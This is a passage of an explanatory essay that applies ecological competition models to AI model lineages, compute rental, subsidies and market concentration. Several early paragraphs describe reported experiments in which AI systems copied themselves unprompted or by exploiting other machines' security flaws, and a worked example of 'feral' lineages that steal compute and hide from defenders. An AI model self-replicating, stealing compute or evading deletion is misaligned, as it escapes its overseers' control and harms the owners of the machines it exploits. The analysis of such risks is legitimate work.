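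Boudry also discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. Müller and colleagues had cited it as a step towards an ecosystem, but its human designers chose the benchmarks that determine which agents reproduce. Decades of selection have also made chess programs far stronger than any human player without making them harder to control. Boudry accepts that some AI will probably go feral eventually and would be very hard to eradicate, but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with domesticated AI helping the defenders.

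In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that breeding can fail even while people control it, because people have to judge a complex AI system by its behaviour, and tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without being explicitly told to, or copied themselves by exploiting security flaws in other machines. They acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve, but argue that they could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Given the stakes, they would regulate now instead of waiting for proof.

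The experiments show that models can copy themselves, but not that a population of them can obtain enough compute to keep growing without human support, which the ecosystem scenario requires. Boudry therefore describes the present better, though that could change. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need a measurable way to tell when a system has become evolvable enough to require controls. One useful measure would be the share of a lineage's compute that no person chose to give it.

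The R* rule still applies under domestication. In the chip-rental model, people already buy the work and rent the chips, and if they all want the same work, one lineage can still displace the rest. But breeders who want different things create separate markets, which can support more lineages.

Feral AI would fit the original biological model more closely, because a break-even compute price matters little to a lineage that steals its compute. Its loss rate would be the rate at which defenders find and delete its copies. Suppose feral lineages X and Y both have a maximum growth rate of 1 a day, with half-saturation constants of 10 and 5. If defenders delete a fifth of each lineage's copies every day, X's R* is 2.5 and Y's is 1.25, so Y wins. If X hides better and loses only a tenth of its copies a day, its R* falls to 1.11 and X wins, even though Y still copies itself faster at any given level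 of compute.

The antibiotic comparison implies that clean-up efforts favour the lineage with the lowest loss rate. The comparison with computer viruses suggests how several lineages could survive. If defenders concentrate on the most common lineage, its loss rate rises as it spreads, while rare lineages attract less attention and can recover.

### Chips that a rival cannot reach

The third step of the argument assumes that a lineage able to live on less can get at the resource. Competition for soil nitrate roughly meets this condition, but competition for light, which favours taller plants, does not. Ecologists describe the difference with an exponent, θ:

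a plant's share of the resource is proportional to its size^θ

A plant twice as large as its neighbour gets twice as much of the resource when θ is 1, and four times as much when θ is 2. The R* rule assumes that larger plants don't get a more than proportional share. A rival theory by the ecologist Philip Grime assumes that they do, and predicts that plants win by growing fast and becoming large.

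A company can pre-empt chips by owning them or by signing a long contract for them. In the earlier example, a newcomer bid the price of a chip-hour up to $1.80, more than the $1.60 the resident lineage could pay. If the resident's owner has a three-year contract at $1.20, the lineage stays in business and earns 40 cents per chip-hour.

A newcomer without such a contract may find few chips to bid for. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, an account of the April 2026 shortage, reports that the chip-rental company CoreWeave had started to require three-year contracts from smaller customers instead of one-year ones. Anthropic was short of capacity too. Its service for software developers was available 98.95 percent of the time over 90 days, with almost 23 hours of outages. The founder of one software company preferred Anthropic's model but moved to OpenAI because of the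 outages, not the price.

High profit margins also suggest that the lineages have not bid the price of compute up to the most they can pay. 台灣產經新聞網's *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (2026), reporting on research by SemiAnalysis, mentions gross margins above 85 percent on sales through APIs, the interfaces developers use to reach a model. If compute were all of the remaining cost, a company with that margin could pay more than six times as much for chips before losing money on each sale. In the basic model, owners would keep expanding until the margin disappeared, but they can't do that if the chips they want are already under contract to someone else.

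An owner who keeps a less efficient lineage running gives up income, however, and this weakens pre-emption. The owner with the $1.20 contract could rent the chips to the newcomer for $1.80 and earn 60 cents an hour instead of 40. If the owner does so, the contract affects who gets the profit but not which lineage survives.

Companies sometimes do this on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes an agreement by the AI developer xAI to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, and part of Colossus 2, to its competitor Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has about as much computing power as 300,000 H100 chips. OpenAI decided to close its video app Sora, partly to free compute for its own coding and business products.

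Other owners may refuse to lease out their chips, because they might expect their own model to improve, not want to strengthen a competitor, or have a contract that forbids subletting. Forgoing 20 cents per chip per hour on 100,000 chips costs about $175 million a year, which a large company could afford for a long time. A lease can also favour the tenant. According to 台灣產經新聞網, Google agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million chips with no clause letting it take them back, and SemiAnalysis argues that this has held back Google's own models.

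AI computing capacity is growing so fast that contracts for chips not yet made matter more than chips already in place. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, a lineage that has 10 percent of the world's AI compute and adds no chips would have about 0.3 percent after three years.

### How much compute the leading developers use

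No developer is close to holding all the compute. Epoch AI's tentative estimates for the end of 2025 express each developer's supply as an equivalent number of H100 chips:

| Developer | Compute available for its AI work |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | probably over 1 million |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 |
| Google DeepMind | slightly under half of Google's roughly 4 million |
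| Meta Superintelligence Labs | roughly half of Meta's total, which was at most 2.3 million |
| World total in operation | about 16 million |

OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world total, and all five developers together probably used less than half. The rest ran smaller developers' models, open models and other kinds of AI, such as systems that choose what people see on social media. A growing lineage can therefore take chips from work that no rival lineage was doing, although this still raises the price of chips for everyone.

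AI companies can now grow without taking compute from each other, but this could change quickly. Epoch AI describes a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the total supply triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total supply or by taking compute from each other, and their competition would look more like that in a chemostat.

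### When investors cover the losses

A microbe that cannot replace its losses has no one to make up the difference, but an AI lineage may have investors. If they add s dollars to the earnings from each unit of work, the break-even compute price becomes

(w + s − e) / h

In the earlier examples, lineage A can pay up to $1.80 per chip-hour and lineage B up to $1.60 when a unit of work sells for $2. B needs only half a chip-hour per unit, so a subsidy of 10 cents per unit raises its limit by 20 cents, to the same level as A's. A subsidy of 11 cents lets B outbid A and costs investors $110 million on a billion units of work.

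Outside money already pays for compute on a much larger scale. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. In *An update on AI's most important number*, Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) put OpenAI's August revenue at an annual rate of a little over $40 billion. A full year at about that rate would not cover the planned compute, let alone salaries and other costs. A developer can therefore get more chips than its sales would pay for. OpenAI may still make money on each task its models complete, because some of the compute goes into research and training.

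Subsidies can also speed up exclusion. Investors who expect one lineage to become the cheapest may fund its expansion before its earnings could pay for it. Investors who want a return have to stop funding a lineage that never becomes profitable, but a government that wanted a national model might go on paying indefinitely.

### How long exclusion would take

The fifth step of the argument, that one lineage remains, needs the contest to last long enough. Suppose two lineages start with equal shares and their growth rates differ by a constant amount, d, per year. The ratio between them after t years is e^(dt), so a ratio of 99 to 1 takes

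t = ln 99 / d ≈ 4.6 / d

| Difference in growth rates, per year | Years from equal shares to 99 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 |
| 0.29 | 16 |
| 1 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 2.3 |

With a difference of 0.1, the ratio rises by about 10.5 percent a year. With a difference of 2, it rises more than sevenfold.

Both slow and fast contests are realistic. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Their logarithmic growth rates therefore differ by about 0.29 a year, and at that difference equal shares would take about 16 years to become 99 to 1. Revenue has diverged faster. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026, while OpenAI's roughly tripled in the year to August. These figures imply a difference of a little over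 2 a year, which would produce the same shift in about two years if it lasted.

Spending and revenue only roughly indicate how many chips a lineage uses, but both companies are growing by these measures. Under the R* rule, the loser shrinks. While the supply of compute triples every year, however, a less efficient lineage can lose share for a long time and still grow.

Models are replaced before the slower contests finish. The software founder who left Anthropic in April 2026 had preferred Opus 4.6. By November, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. If a model is replaced after six months, a growth advantage of 0.1 raises its share of a two-way market from 50 to 51 percent, and an advantage of 2 raises it to 73 percent. To reach 99 percent in that time, it would need an advantage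 of about 9.2, which would multiply the ratio of its share to its rival's almost 10,000-fold in a year.

If we count a model and its successors from the same design as one lineage, the contest continues from one release to the next, but the leader can change each time. A lineage that has an advantage of 2 for half of every year and a disadvantage of 1.8 for the other half has an average advantage of 0.1, so it would take 46 years to reach 99 to 1. Harris's lineage exponent averages growth across generations in the same way.

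Owners can remove their own models much faster than competition would. OpenAI scheduled the Sora app to close on April 26, 2026, and developers' access to Sora to end in September. It could do this without a rival first bidding up the price of chips until Sora became unaffordable.

### Copying a cheaper method

A less efficient lineage can also survive by becoming more efficient. Lo and Zhao's *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a companion to their model of humans and AI, compares a population that adapts only through selection with one that can also learn. In each generation, one of two actions succeeds, and only the individuals that chose it reproduce. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if it divides its members between the actions in proportion to each action's chance of success.

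Suppose the first action's chance of success rises permanently from 50 to 80 percent, and one individual in a million already belongs to a lineage that divides its members 80 to 20. Under selection alone, that lineage has to spread through the whole population, and Lo and Zhao's equations imply that recovering 99 percent of the lost growth takes about 85 generations on average. If the other lineage instead learns, and passes on enough to close a fifth of its remaining gap to the 80-20 division in each generation, the population recovers as much within 12 generations, even if no one starts with that division. The better lineage doesn't have to replace the other, because its advantage fades as the other improves.

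Copying a rival's cost savings would have a similar effect. Suppose a lineage starts with a growth advantage of 2 a year, but its rival halves the remaining advantage every six months. The ratio of their market shares levels off at about 4.2 to 1, so the rival keeps 19 percent of the market. The leader can reach 99 to 1 only if each halving takes more than about 19 months.

Methods can spread through published research, open models and people who change jobs. 台灣產經新聞網 reports that two of Google's best-known researchers, Noam Shazeer and John Jumper, left for OpenAI and Anthropic within a short period. Harris's model leaves out this spread of methods, because its programs cannot merge or reuse one another's parts. Hanson's prediction that designers will borrow parts from everywhere fits the industry better on this point.

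Lo and Zhao also find that a system improves faster if it generates several variants of its behaviour and keeps the best one. If it chooses the best by the wrong measure, generating more variants leads it to the wrong behaviour sooner. A developer that cuts the cost per token when buyers care about finished work could fall further behind this way.

A rival that fully copies the leader's efficiency improvement has the same R* as the leader, so their shares depend on history and chance. If it copies the leader's weights, it is running the same lineage.

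### One lineage, many owners

Even if one lineage excluded all the others, it might not belong to one company. Any company with enough chips can run an open model, so if the winner were open, a thousand competing firms could run copies of it. The copies would share the same flaws, but no firm could control the rest. Several companies can run a closed model too. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud service, and Epoch AI estimates that counting this compute might raise OpenAI's total by around 25 percent. OpenAI receives part of the revenue but does not control how Microsoft operates the chips.

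One company can also support several lineages. Google uses about half of its AI compute for its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use Google's own Gemini models. DeepMind and other internal systems share the rest. Google also rents chips to Anthropic, so it could still earn money from Anthropic if Anthropic's models outcompeted Gemini.

In the chip-rental model, chip owners get much of the gain from exclusion. When the newcomer pushes the price from $1.60 to $1.80, its profit falls to zero, and the chip owners collect the extra 20 cents an hour. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute. A company with a much larger share could become dominant while dozens of lineages survived, because it could decide which of them got chips.

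Exclusion would concentrate power most if the surviving lineage had a single owner who kept the weights secret and controlled the chips. Governments could prevent such a takeover by centrally controlling the reproduction of AI systems, as Müller and colleagues recommend, but whoever exercised that control would have power over every lineage.
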